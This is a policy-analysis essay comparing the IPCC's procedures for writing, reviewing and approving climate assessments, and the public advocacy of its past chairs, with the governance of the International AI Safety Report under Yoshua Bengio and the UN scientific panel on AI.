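Nobody at the IPCC has as much power over a report as Bengio has over the AI report. Member governments elect a leadership group called the Bureau, which includes the IPCC chair and the co-chairs of three Working Groups. The groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it, and each produces one volume of an assessment. The IPCC chair leads the writing of only the Synthesis Report, which combines their findings. The IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013) require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". The AI report's rules include much the same requirement, but make Bengio alone responsible for meeting it.

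### A disputed sentence, from outline to approval

In a long appendix to those principles, the IPCC (2013) describes how it makes reports. To see how the steps work, suppose a team of authors wants to write that the collapse of a major ice sheet this century is "unlikely". Some specialists find this complacent, and some governments find it alarmist.

The process starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate people to attend, and the elected leaders of the Working Group choose among them. The full Panel of governments then decides whether to commission the report, and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments can affect the ice-sheet sentence before anyone writes it, by agreeing an outline that gives little space to unlikely disasters. Some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel"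 in outlines. The IPCC chair can argue for a different outline but can't impose one.

The Working Group's leaders also choose the authors, largely from lists that governments and observer organisations supply. Each team should reflect the range of scientific views and include people from developing countries, as well as both newcomers and veterans. Choosing one glaciologist over another could change the sentence more than any later edit, so the co-chairs have real influence. The IPCC chair's role is less clear. In a March 2026 paper on reviewing its rules, the IPCC (2026) recorded its chair's remark that there was "genuine confusion" about whether each Working Group or the whole Bureau was responsible for selecting authors.

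The authors then write a first draft, in which they must identify competing views with significant scientific support and give the arguments for them. Outside experts review this draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to review a revised version. One reviewer might argue that new observations make collapse about as likely as not, while a government might want the sentence deleted. The authors decide how to handle both comments. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected and why.

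Two to four review editors oversee each chapter without writing any of it. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment, advise on controversial points, and report in writing to the governments. If experts still differ significantly on the science, the review editors must make sure an annex describes the disagreement. They couldn't change "unlikely", because the authors remain responsible for the text, but they could expose a team that had ignored its critics. One of them normally belongs to the Working Group's leadership, so they are not all outsiders. The AI report's rules create no equivalent post.

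The co-chairs are responsible for drafting the Summary for Policymakers, the part that ministers are most likely to read. They have the most control over the ice-sheet sentence at this stage, because they could leave it out or open a paragraph with it. Governments comment on the draft in writing, then their delegates meet to approve it line by line. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), chapter authors take part in the approval to make sure that any changes are scientifically robust and consistent with the full report. Delegates therefore couldn't change "unlikely" to "likely" if that contradicted the chapter, but they could still cut the sentence or surround it with so many qualifications that few readers would notice it.

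Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without going through them line by line, so a sentence that delegates cut from the summary would probably survive there, along with the evidence for it. Delegates must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they explain their differing views and can have them recorded. It is less clear what then happens to the summary. Şiir Kılkış, a member of the Bureau, called the lack of a plan for this a "void" in the rules.

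The IPCC chair is directly involved in the wording of only the Synthesis Report. The chair nominates the writing team after consulting the co-chairs, but the Bureau has to agree. Governments approve this report's summary line by line too, over five to seven working days, and it has to be consistent with the earlier volumes. An IPCC chair convinced that the ice sheet would collapse could press for the sentence to appear prominently. To change "unlikely" to "likely", the chair would have to persuade the other writers and every delegation, and would still have to explain why the new wording differed from the chapter's.

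### Fixed words for likelihood

IPCC authors must use words such as "unlikely" with set meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all three Working Groups a common way to describe uncertainty, known as calibrated language. GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports, reproduces the scale that defines these words.

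| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". In the previous assessment, published in 2007, they did not overlap. "Likely" then meant 66 to 90%, and "very likely" began at 90%, according to the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*.

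Authors also state how much confidence they have in a finding. *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC*, a summary by the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT), explains that confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on the level of agreement. The IPCC illustrates this with a grid of limited, medium or robust evidence against low, medium or high agreement, and confidence is greatest where the evidence is robust and agreement is high. In 2007, the IPCC had instead defined "high confidence" as about an eight in ten chance of being correct, which readers could easily mistake for a likelihood.

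This vocabulary would have made it easier to notice the AI report's switch from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" in its account of loss of control. An IPCC team would have had to move from one probability range to another, and reviewers could have asked what evidence justified the move. Because there is so little direct evidence on loss of control, an IPCC team might well have reported low confidence and declined to give a probability. Bengio's writers did something similar in substance when they called the likelihood "highly contentious".

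The scale works less well for catastrophes. A one in four chance of disaster and a one in a million chance are both "unlikely", although no sensible government would treat them alike. Authors can also correctly describe an 8% risk as either "unlikely" or "very unlikely". A chair could use this choice to alarm or reassure people, unless the authors also gave their own numerical range.

### The review of 2010

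The guidance on uncertainty was partly a response to an outside review of the IPCC. After the media reported errors in the 2007 assessment, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and the IPCC chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. The IPCC had already admitted in January 2010 that the quality of its assessments depended on "absolute adherence" to its standards, including a thorough check of every source. The IPCC's current chair quotes that statement in slides on its procedures (Skea, 2025).

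Skea lists four sets of changes that followed the Council's recommendations: revised procedures with a protocol for correcting errors, new arrangements for governance and management, a conflict-of-interest policy, and a communications strategy. The IPCC accepted most of the recommendations at a meeting in Busan, South Korea, in October 2010. In Kampala in November 2011, it made procedural decisions on the transparency of reviews and the running of approval sessions, among other subjects (IPCC, 2011). It completed the main reforms by June 2012.

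The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy of this kind before the review. According to a background paper by the IPCC (2011), the Council suggested borrowing from the policy of the US National Research Council, which distinguishes strong points of view from conflicts of interest. The Council also wanted to limit the burden on scientists, who volunteer for the IPCC.

### Interests and strong views

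The IPCC's current policy (IPCC, 2024) distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. Believing that a view is correct is not a conflict of interest if the person doesn't stand to gain from it personally. By this standard, Bengio's support for SB 1047 was evidence of bias at most.

Bengio's position at LawZero is harder to classify. It is a professional interest that could affect his objectivity, which fits the policy's main definition of a conflict. But the policy's next paragraph describes a conflict as a chance to secure "a direct and material gain" from what a report concludes. LawZero might gain this way, but Bengio might not. An IPCC committee would have to decide which paragraph mattered more. In the March 2026 paper, the Bureau asked for a clearer definition.

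The committee would at least know about LawZero. Candidates for the Bureau, including for chair, fill in a disclosure form before their election and, once elected, report any changes every year. The form covers research funding, seats on the boards of nonprofits and advocacy groups, and anything else outsiders might perceive as a conflict. Only current interests count, but the IPCC counts a pending job application as current. By analogy, LawZero's funding talks with Canada would probably have counted in February 2026, months before the money was announced.

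One question on the form comes close to covering advocacy. It asks whether the person is providing expert opinion or testimony "as part of a regulatory, legislative or judicial process" for a company or other organisation. Bengio's statement for Encode AI, a co-sponsor of SB 53, would arguably require him to answer yes. A letter he signed on his own behalf might not, even if it did more to help a bill pass. Answering yes doesn't disqualify anyone, and the form exists only to help the committee look for conflicts.

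The committee consists of the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two people with legal expertise from the UN agencies that sponsor the IPCC. Its members are largely judging their own colleagues, but must step aside when their own case comes up. Someone with a conflict can resolve it by, for example, selling an investment or withdrawing from the relevant discussions and decisions. A candidate for chair who can't resolve a conflict is not eligible for election. The policy allows an exception for authors who offer a unique contribution, if the committee publishes the conflict and its reasons for allowing it, but not for the chair.

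Readers see very little of this because the forms are confidential, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. Even some Bureau members find the system hard to follow. In the March 2026 paper, Diana Ürge-Vorsatz and Oliver Geden called it "opaque" about what happens after someone declares an interest, and Sonia Seneviratne and Ürge-Vorsatz complained that the Working Groups treated similar cases differently. The IPCC's advantage over the AI report is that people other than the chair examine the chair's interests, but the IPCC gives the public little more information about them.

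### Balancing one person

The IPCC addresses bias by selecting author and review teams with "a balance of perspectives". It expects the members of a team to have different views and affiliations, so that their strong opinions balance each other. Members don't have to be neutral, which would be impractical in a field where most experts have opinions. But somebody has to decide which perspectives to include, and a team with one author from each side of a dispute would mislead readers if nearly all the evidence favoured one side. The requirement that competing views have significant scientific support helps with that decision, although people can disagree about what counts as significant.

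The policy proposes balancing perspectives through selection only for teams, since this can't work for a single person, and it offers no separate remedy for a biased chair. When applying its rules on conflicts of interest, the IPCC considers whether people hold responsibility alone or share it, and how much influence they have over the content. By the same reasoning, a strongly opinionated chair with sole control would call for more caution than an equally opinionated author on a team of 15. The IPCC mostly avoids this problem by giving its chair little control over the text.

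Bengio has used the remedy where it applies, by choosing some writers and advisers who disagree with him. But he has the final say, so the team's balance, which was supposed to offset his views, depends on his goodwill.

A second chair with different views would fit the IPCC's approach better, particularly if both had to agree on contested passages. They might publish two descriptions of the evidence where they couldn't agree on one. That would be untidy, but it would show policymakers exactly where two competent scientists disagreed. The arrangement would be slower, and it could fail if one chair blocked every sentence the other proposed.

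### What IPCC leaders may say in public

In its communications strategy, the IPCC (2016) requires people who speak for it officially to keep to factual information from approved reports and avoid statements that "could be interpreted as advocacy". Its concern is credibility, which even "a perceived departure from objectivity" could undermine, according to a report on an IPCC expert meeting about communication. Rules against advocacy therefore matter to the IPCC even when a leader's statements have no effect on the science.

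The IPCC is less strict about what its leaders say in their own right. In the plan for carrying out the strategy, the IPCC (2018) warns that speakers who publicly advocate climate policies may harm its reputation. Bureau members and authors "must make it clear" when they are speaking in another capacity. The chair, vice-chairs and co-chairs should be particularly careful, because people are likely to attribute their statements to the IPCC "in whatever capacity they speak". They should consult the IPCC's communications manager beforehand if possible. The IPCC also advises Bureau members not to use their IPCC titles in forewords for interest groups.

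An IPCC chair who endorsed a climate bill as a private citizen would go against this advice, but might not break any rule. The paragraphs on representing the IPCC also include no penalty. Under the same guidance, Bengio could have signed the letter for SB 1047, but he should have told readers that he wasn't speaking for the AI report. He signed as a professor, which arguably made his capacity clear. But according to the IPCC, people still associate visible officials with their role even when the officials don't mention it.

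### What government approval costs

Line-by-line approval shifts power from individual scientists to governments, which have their own interests. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, examined government comments on the draft summary of the IPCC's latest report on limiting climate change. They argue that ties between governments and authors of the same nationality can bias such reports. If they are right, a team that looks balanced by country may still include authors sympathetic to some governments. Outsiders can investigate this at the IPCC because it publishes the comments, but nobody could do a similar study of the AI report.

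Governments can also weaken the text. In *Delays and Disagreements*, Merner (2025) reported "the weakening of scientific language" at a meeting in Hangzhou, China, where delegates from nearly 190 countries were planning the next assessment. Merner works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for action on climate change, and may notice softened wording more readily than exaggeration. The account still suggests that dilution can begin during planning, long before delegates see a summary.

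Delay is easier to document. In October 2025, governments failed to agree on a timeline for the current assessment, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on UN environmental meetings. Many wanted the main reports finished in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Others wanted more time to examine the drafts, and both camps said they were defending the interests of developing countries. Governments agreed to let work continue in 2026 without settling the dispute. According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, the proposed cycle would take about six and a half years, roughly as long as each of the last two. Robert Vautard, a co-chair, said the uncertainty was stressful for authors and for scientists hoping to submit research.

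Even a shorter IPCC report on one subject takes years. Governments had agreed on the outline of the IPCC's report on cities by August 2024, and an IPCC press release gives March 2027 as the planned publication date. An AI report on that schedule would have an outline older than OpenAI's o3 and would still be unpublished in October 2026.

The meeting where governments debate the wording of a Synthesis Report and approve it takes up only about a week of that time. The two review rounds take at least 14 weeks, and finding authors, assessing the literature and revising drafts take much longer. Government approval therefore explains only part of the difference in speed, and the AI report might be able to borrow some of the IPCC's practices without becoming as slow.

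### The two sets of rules compared

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the chair | Governments elect the chair after a committee checks for conflicts | The UK government appointed Bengio |
| Scope | Governments agree the outline | The Chair decides |
| Writers | Elected Working Group leaders choose them | The Chair appoints them |
| Final wording | Authors control the chapters; governments and authors agree the summaries | The Chair decides |
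| Disclosure | Compulsory forms, which stay confidential | Affiliations are public; no published declarations |
| Recorded dissent | Authors describe scientific disputes; governments can have objections recorded | Panel members can have objections recorded; writers and advisers have no such right |
| Review comments | Public, with the authors' responses | Unpublished |
| Advocacy | Forbidden in official statements; leaders should take care elsewhere | No rule |
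| Speed | About six and a half years for a full cycle | Six months for the interim report; about a year between full reports |

The AI report's rules are clearer than the IPCC's in one respect, because its 2024 procedures set out what the Chair can do. According to the March 2026 paper, the IPCC chair has no formal terms of reference. This gap matters less at the IPCC because the chair can't rewrite a chapter, but it could matter in a dispute over authors or the work programme.

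Several of the IPCC's safeguards don't depend on government approval. Bengio's team could adopt a fixed scale for likelihood, and the panel could appoint two or three review editors to report on how the writers handled objections. An outside committee could review the interests of everyone with authority over the text, including Bengio. The secretariat already collates the panel's comments and could publish them with the writers' answers after each edition. This would not delay the report, although somebody would have to write the answers. Companies might be less candid about their safeguards if their comments became public. The secretariat could withhold technical details that would help an attacker and publish the rest.

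## IPCC chairs who spoke on policy

Governments have elected four IPCC chairs since the mid-1990s: Robert Watson, Rajendra Pachauri, Hoesung Lee and Jim Skea. All four commented publicly on climate policy, some much more cautiously than others. None had as much control over a report as Bengio, so their experience tells us more about how advocacy affects a chair than about how it affects an assessment. Watson served before the IPCC adopted its rules on conflicts of interest and public statements, as did Pachauri for most of his time in office.

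### Robert Watson and the Kyoto Protocol

Watson, an atmospheric chemist and the chief scientist of the World Bank, became chair in 1996. In November 2000 he spoke as IPCC chair at UN climate talks, where governments were debating how to carry out the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. In his *Report to the Sixth Conference of the Parties* (Watson, 2000), he told them that "now is the time for the ratification and implementation of the Kyoto Protocol" if they wanted to meet its targets.

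Watson was supporting a named treaty here, although he phrased his support as a condition. Countries were unlikely to meet the targets of a treaty they hadn't ratified, so part of the sentence was hardly controversial. But he ended by telling the delegates that the welfare of future generations was in their hands, and he made the Kyoto remark before he reviewed findings from approved IPCC reports. A delegate couldn't easily tell whether this was the IPCC's view or only its chair's. The following February, according to The Japan Times' *Joint effort imperative on climate change* (2001), he said countries must settle their differences at that year's talks.

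The IPCC was finishing its third assessment while Watson was making these statements, so his opponents could search it for signs of his influence. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* reports that the volume on physical science had 123 lead authors and that governments unanimously approved its summary in Shanghai in January 2001 after going through it line by line. The US National Academy of Sciences then reviewed the IPCC's work at the White House's request. It reaffirmed the conclusion that people had caused most of the previous 50 years' warming, according to NRDC's *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move*, a press release from an environmental group that wanted Watson to stay. Neither check was designed to detect a chair's influence, but a badly slanted summary would have had to pass both.

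Energy lobbyists accused Watson of bias. *Dispute Arises Over a Push to Change Climate Panel* (Revkin, 2002) reported their complaint that he was building a scientific case for cutting coal and oil use, but described no passage that he had altered. Grist, an environmental news site, also wrote that the IPCC had begun "advocating more openly" for climate policy under Watson, which suggests that people besides his opponents had noticed a change in its public stance.

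### The ExxonMobil memo and the vote of 2002

On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after the Shanghai meeting, the ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol faxed a memo to the White House asking, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" He also argued for delaying the IPCC's work and recommended two prominent climate sceptics, Richard Lindzen and John Christy, for posts managing American participation, according to the Climate Files archive entry *2001 ExxonMobil's Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*. Revkin reported that Randol had accused Watson of using leaked drafts to further a "personal agenda". This accusation was about Watson's conduct, but an oil company had reason to dislike the IPCC's findings no matter how discreet its chair was.

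The United States did not renominate Watson. India nominated Pachauri, an engineer and economist, and this was the only nomination to arrive by the March 2002 deadline, as Giles (2002) reported in *Nature*. The State Department endorsed Pachauri on 2 April. European governments then nominated Watson, and British delegates proposed that the two men share the post, but developing countries rejected the idea. On 19 April, Pachauri won a secret ballot with 76 votes to Watson's 49. The IPCC's *Draft Report of the Nineteenth Session* (2003) also lists seven votes for José Goldemberg of Brazil and one invalid vote.

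American officials explained their choice in different ways. In *NOAA Scientist Nominated to Climate Change Post* (2002), the U.S. Department of State pointed out that Pachauri would be the first chair from a developing country. The officials also nominated Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist known for her work on the ozone hole, to co-chair the physical science group, an odd choice if they had only wanted to weaken the IPCC's science. An unnamed official said more bluntly, in Mail & Guardian's *Don't like the message?* (2002), that the administration was "unhappy with Watson", who had criticised President George W. Bush's response to global warming. After the vote, Harlan Watson, who led the American delegation, insisted that "we weren't against Dr. Watson" (Fowler, *U.S. scientist voted off international climate panel*, 2002).

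*Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (Physics Today, 2002) reports another explanation from delegates. They thought the most important American motive was that the IPCC would have less influence in US politics without an American chair. That motive would have applied equally to an American chair who never mentioned Kyoto.

It is reasonable to infer that Watson's outspokenness contributed to the administration's decision, though the direct evidence is thin. The case that ExxonMobil caused the decision is weaker, because it depends mostly on the match between Randol's requests and what happened a year later. White House officials told Revkin that the letter had no bearing on the decision. Lord Whitty, a British minister, told Parliament that companies had objected to Watson but that he had "no way of telling" whether their objections were crucial (Hansard (2002)). He thought Pachauri's majority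 probably reflected the wish for a chair from a developing country. Whitty's government had backed Watson, so he had no need to defend the result, though he may have preferred not to accuse an ally.

Watson's advocacy explains the other countries' votes even less well. The ballot was secret, so nobody can be certain who voted for whom, but Physics Today reported that Europe and nearly all other industrialised countries supported Watson, while the United States, Japan and developing countries opposed him. Many governments had therefore heard him speak out for five years and still wanted to keep him.

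Soon after becoming chair, Pachauri told Physics Today that the world needed "to go far beyond" the emission cuts in the Kyoto Protocol.

### Pachauri's personal recommendations

In September 2008, days after winning a second term, Pachauri advised people to give up meat for one day a week and then cut down further. Raising animals for food causes large greenhouse gas emissions, and he thought changing their diet was an easy way for individuals to help. The National's *Cut down on meat to save planet* noted that he was a vegetarian. His advice concerned personal behaviour and required no legislation. But the Observer, in an article the Mail & Guardian ran as *Eat less meat and save the planet* (2008), called it the most controversial advice "yet provided by the panel". The IPCC doesn't recommend diets, so the newspaper had attributed the chair's opinion to the whole organisation. His remarks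 drew more criticism than support in Britain, according to Asian Age's *UK flak on Pachauri meat advisory* (2008).

Pachauri chose his words more carefully a year later, about 100 days before governments hoped to agree a new climate treaty. When an AFP journalist asked whether he supported calls to keep atmospheric carbon dioxide below 350 parts per million (ppm), a very ambitious target, he replied that as IPCC chair "I cannot take a position because we do not make recommendations". He then added that "as a human being I am fully supportive of that goal". Mail & Guardian's *Top UN climate scientist backs ambitious CO2 cuts* (2009) quoted both statements and called the endorsement personal.

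Pachauri separated the two roles about as clearly as anyone could in an interview, but the distinction was lost almost at once. A supporter of the target quoted both sentences in full under the HuffPost headline *IPCC Chair Says 350ppm Is the Number*. The writer welcomed the endorsement because it gave the target more credibility and made it "safe" for cautious campaign groups to adopt. Pachauri's opinion was useful to campaigners because he chaired the IPCC, even though he had tried to set that role aside.

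In August 2010 another journalist asked whether he had gone beyond analysis by saying that the IPCC's 2007 assessment would shock governments into action. He answered that he did not advocate any particular response, but that any sensible person would be shocked by the size of the problem, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on Review of Procedures* (2010). His claim that he did not advocate a particular response is hard to reconcile with his advice about meat. He had backed a numerical target and a change in behaviour, though he did not endorse a named bill in any of these statements. The critics in these accounts objected to his public statements, and none identified a sentence in an IPCC report that he had changed to support them.

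### Money and a mistake about glaciers

Pachauri also faced complaints about his income and about the accuracy of the 2007 assessment. These had little to do with his advocacy, but they became public within weeks of each other, and journalists asked about all three at one press conference in 2010.

In December 2009, the Sunday Telegraph claimed that Pachauri was making a fortune from links with carbon trading companies and that payments for his outside work "must run into millions of dollars". He directed The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), an Indian research charity, and his work for the IPCC was unpaid. TERI asked the accountants KPMG to examine his finances from April 2008 to December 2009. KPMG found no evidence that he had profited personally from his advisory roles in a way that would create a conflict of interest, according to Monbiot and Randerson's *IPCC Head Pachauri's Financial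 Dealings Spotless, Review Concludes*. His salary was £45,000 a year. Over the 21 months he received at most about £2,200 more, from two Indian power commissions, articles, lectures, books and awards, and he gave TERI a prize worth 200,000 rupees that he could have kept. The newspaper removed its article and apologised in August 2010.

That refuted the claim that he had enriched himself, but it left open whether his role at TERI created a conflict of interest. *Climate Chief Cleared Over Payments* (Harvey, 2010) reports that companies including Toyota and Credit Suisse had paid the institute for his advice, and as its director he had a professional interest in that income. Pachauri said that he had disclosed his board membership at a company linked to the Indian government, and he agreed that the IPCC needed a conflict-of-interest policy, which it did not yet have.

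The complaint about accuracy was justified. In the 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change, the authors wrote that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was "very high" if they kept shrinking at the same rate (quoted in Raloff, *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*). They had relied on a report by the conservation group WWF that was not based on peer-reviewed research, according to Sustainability Matters' *Glaciologist responds to doubts over Himalayan melt* (2010). Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against climate science, traces the date to a New Scientist article from about ten years earlier. The scientist whose comment the magazine reported had since called it "speculative". In a statement on 20 January, the IPCC (2010) admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

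None of these accounts links the mistake to Pachauri, and careless use of sources is enough to explain it. The mistake appeared in one paragraph of a 938-page volume. The chapter's authors controlled its wording, and governments did not approve it line by line. But the mistake exaggerated a danger that Pachauri was urging governments to take seriously, so a suspicious reader could easily have blamed his campaigning.

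Even so, people held Pachauri responsible. Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on* reports that John Sauven of Greenpeace and the journalist George Monbiot, both convinced of the danger of climate change, called on him to resign. But Monbiot defended him against the financial allegations in *The Smearing of an Innocent man* (2010), calling him "scrupulous to the point of self-denial".

Pachauri remained chair for more than four years after the InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC in August 2010. Climate Home News reported that he stepped down in February 2015 to face allegations, which he denied, that he had sexually harassed a TERI employee. He did not leave over his policy statements, his income or the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers.

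### Hoesung Lee and Jim Skea

Lee, a South Korean energy economist, became chair in October 2015. Just after his election, he told Reuters that he favoured wider carbon pricing, which makes polluters pay for the carbon dioxide they emit (Doyle (2015), in *South Korea's Lee To Head U.N. Panel of Climate Scientists*). He was supporting a type of policy that governments can adopt through many laws and at many prices.

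Lee started his career in the 1970s at Exxon, whose lobbyist later tried to have Watson replaced, and he wanted the IPCC to draw more on what businesses know, as Darby reported. An opponent could have used his time at Exxon to accuse him of bias towards industry. Even the IPCC's current rules would not have required him to declare it.

Lee was careful to defer to governments on targets. When the UN asked him in a 2018 interview what had to happen to keep warming to 1.5 °C, he began by explaining that governments had set this goal themselves in 2015 and had asked the IPCC for information about it. Editors still gave him more personal authority than he claimed. The Conversation's *IPCC chair Hoesung Lee* introduced him as "the world's most important climate expert", a description based more on his office than on his research in economics.

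Skea, a British scientist, won the chairmanship on 26 July 2023 by 90 votes to 69. In his speech to the delegates he called climate change "an existential threat to our planet", according to the IPCC. Within days he said it was unhelpful to imply that warming of 1.5 °C was an existential threat to humanity, according to DW's *Don't overstate 1.5 degrees C threat, new IPCC head says* (2023). Clean Energy Wire quotes his explanation: "Constantly just sending out the message that we are all doomed paralyses people."

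Skea's two views are consistent, because climate change as a whole could threaten the planet even if passing 1.5 °C did not threaten humanity's survival. But the two statements encouraged very different headlines. *Cool it* (2023), in the British magazine The Spectator, presented him as casting doubt on the environmental movement's "apocalyptic claims". He hadn't supported a law or proposed a different limit, but people who disliked climate campaigners could still quote him against them. A chair who appeals for calm can be as biased as one who warns of danger. Skea's remark that doom "paralyses people" was itself an empirical claim about psychology.

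Two weeks later, in Axios' *UN climate panel chair* (2023), he described the 1.5 °C limit as "a big ask". This was a judgement about whether governments would meet a target they had already chosen. He also said that policymakers wanted more practical information, and faster, but that the IPCC had to provide it without being "policy prescriptive".

Nobody in these accounts showed that Lee's or Skea's opinions had affected an IPCC report. Nobody could have shown this for Skea, because the IPCC has not yet published the main reports of the assessment he leads.

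### How Bengio's advocacy differs

Bengio has backed more specific measures than any of the four chairs. The table compares each chair's public positions while in office.

| Chair | Named law or treaty | Numerical target | Other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | Kyoto Protocol | The treaty's own targets | Agreement at the 2001 climate talks |
| Pachauri | None, but wanted cuts far beyond Kyoto's | 350 ppm of carbon dioxide | Eating less meat |
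| Lee | None | Left the choice to governments | Wider carbon pricing |
| Skea | None | Called 1.5 °C "a big ask" | Less alarming language |
| Bengio | SB 1047, SB 813 and SB 53 | None | A ban on superintelligence, licences and treaties |

Watson's support for Kyoto is the nearest equivalent to Bengio's letters. Governments had already negotiated the treaty, and Watson was urging them to finish what they had begun. Bengio took a more specific side, urging legislators to pass bills they were still debating. But he made less use of his office, since he signed as a professor while Watson spoke as IPCC chair.

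Pachauri's answer about 350 ppm was better than either approach, because people who read the whole interview could tell the two roles apart. But the HuffPost headline shows that such a statement can achieve little once other people repeat it.

No one has proved that an IPCC chair slanted a report, but that is not very reassuring about Bengio, who has far more control over the wording than those chairs had. He would also find it harder to survive a mistake like the one about glaciers. If the AI report exaggerated a risk he had campaigned on, he could not reply that a separate team had the final say over the chapter.

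LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, raises the same question that KPMG left open about TERI, and an audit of Bengio's income could not answer it either.

No known document connects the American decision not to sign the 2026 AI report to Bengio's advocacy. That is weak evidence that there was no connection, since in Watson's case Randol's memo came to light only in April 2002, about 14 months after he sent it. Even then, people disagreed about why the United States had abandoned Watson. The United States could stay in the IPCC and vote for a different chair, and it nominated one of its own scientists to help lead the next assessment. The governments that nominate the AI report's panel have no vote on who chairs it, so a government that objects to Bengio has less reason to stay.

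## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has very different rules and gives him no final say. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and its members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel therefore roughly shows what happens when the same scientist, with the same public views, works on much the same subject with far less formal power.

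### The founding resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the panel, gives it 40 members. They serve for three years "in their personal capacity", not as representatives of their countries or employers. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 candidates, whom the Assembly appoints. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel writes a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report every year and can add briefs on particular topics. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

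Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal interests "that may affect impartiality or independence", and members must keep doing so after their appointment. The UN rule covers LawZero more clearly than the IPCC's policy does, because the UN rule has no passage about direct and material gain. It might even cover Bengio's support for particular bills, if a public commitment counts as a personal interest. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations, and it includes no procedure for examining them and no rule on when a member should step aside.

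More than 2,600 people applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. The Inquirer reported that the Trump administration objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members. They don't represent their government, so the United States can't remove its name from the panel's work as it did with the 2026 AI report.

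Some members of the UN panel work for AI companies. The Slovak news agency SITA's report *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* names Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Both companies have reviewed drafts of Bengio's AI report, but their employees are among the authors on the UN panel.

### A co-chair without the final word

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The resolution gives the co-chairs only one specific task, to discuss the panel's work with the General Assembly up to twice a year, and no authority over the text.

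Suppose Bengio wanted to write that people will probably lose control of AI within ten years. As Chair of the AI report, he could include that sentence even if everyone else objected. On the UN panel, he would have to persuade Ressa and enough of the other 38 members, although the resolution does not specify how many. He did not appoint those members and cannot replace them. They are also authors with the same status as him, whereas the Senior Advisers to the AI report only give advice.

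A co-chair still has more influence than an ordinary member. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) prepared its preliminary report through a three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings, which the co-chairs facilitated. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. With so little time, the co-chairs could affect the result just by choosing what to discuss first and when to move on.

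Bengio also came to the panel with a finished assessment of much of the same evidence. The UN panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report on the progress of AI capabilities, and the panel's summary describes an "evidence dilemma", a term Bengio's writers had used since 2025. At the launch, Bengio told journalists that governments faced "what has been called an evidence dilemma", but did not mention that his other report had used the term. When the two assessments agree, readers should not treat them as independent confirmation.

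The UN panel describes the dilemma in a less balanced way than the 2026 AI report does. In its summary, the panel warns that by the time the evidence exists, "it might be too late" to make decisions, but doesn't mention that acting early can do harm, as Bengio and his writers had in February. Forty people without a dominant chair therefore wrote a passage that favours early action more than the one Bengio controlled. This is only one passage, written in a hurry, but it suggests that taking the final say away from a chair does not by itself make a text neutral.

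The UN panel has also expressed some views on policy, despite the ban on recommendations. In a passage on freely available models, it wrote that bodies like the United Nations "can play a critical role in coordinating global standards". That may be true, but the finding favors the UN, which set up and supports the panel.

### Bengio on evidence and preferences

Journalists at the launch repeatedly asked for recommendations. One asked why the members hadn't proposed an international body to examine new models before release. According to the UN's machine-generated transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and "pollute our ability" to provide evidence.

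An AFP reporter pressed Bengio on climate change, saying that describing the science had not been enough and that many IPCC experts had since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio answered that truth and preferences are different, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. But he also said that many scientists were active in policy discussions outside the UN, "and Maria and I are among them".

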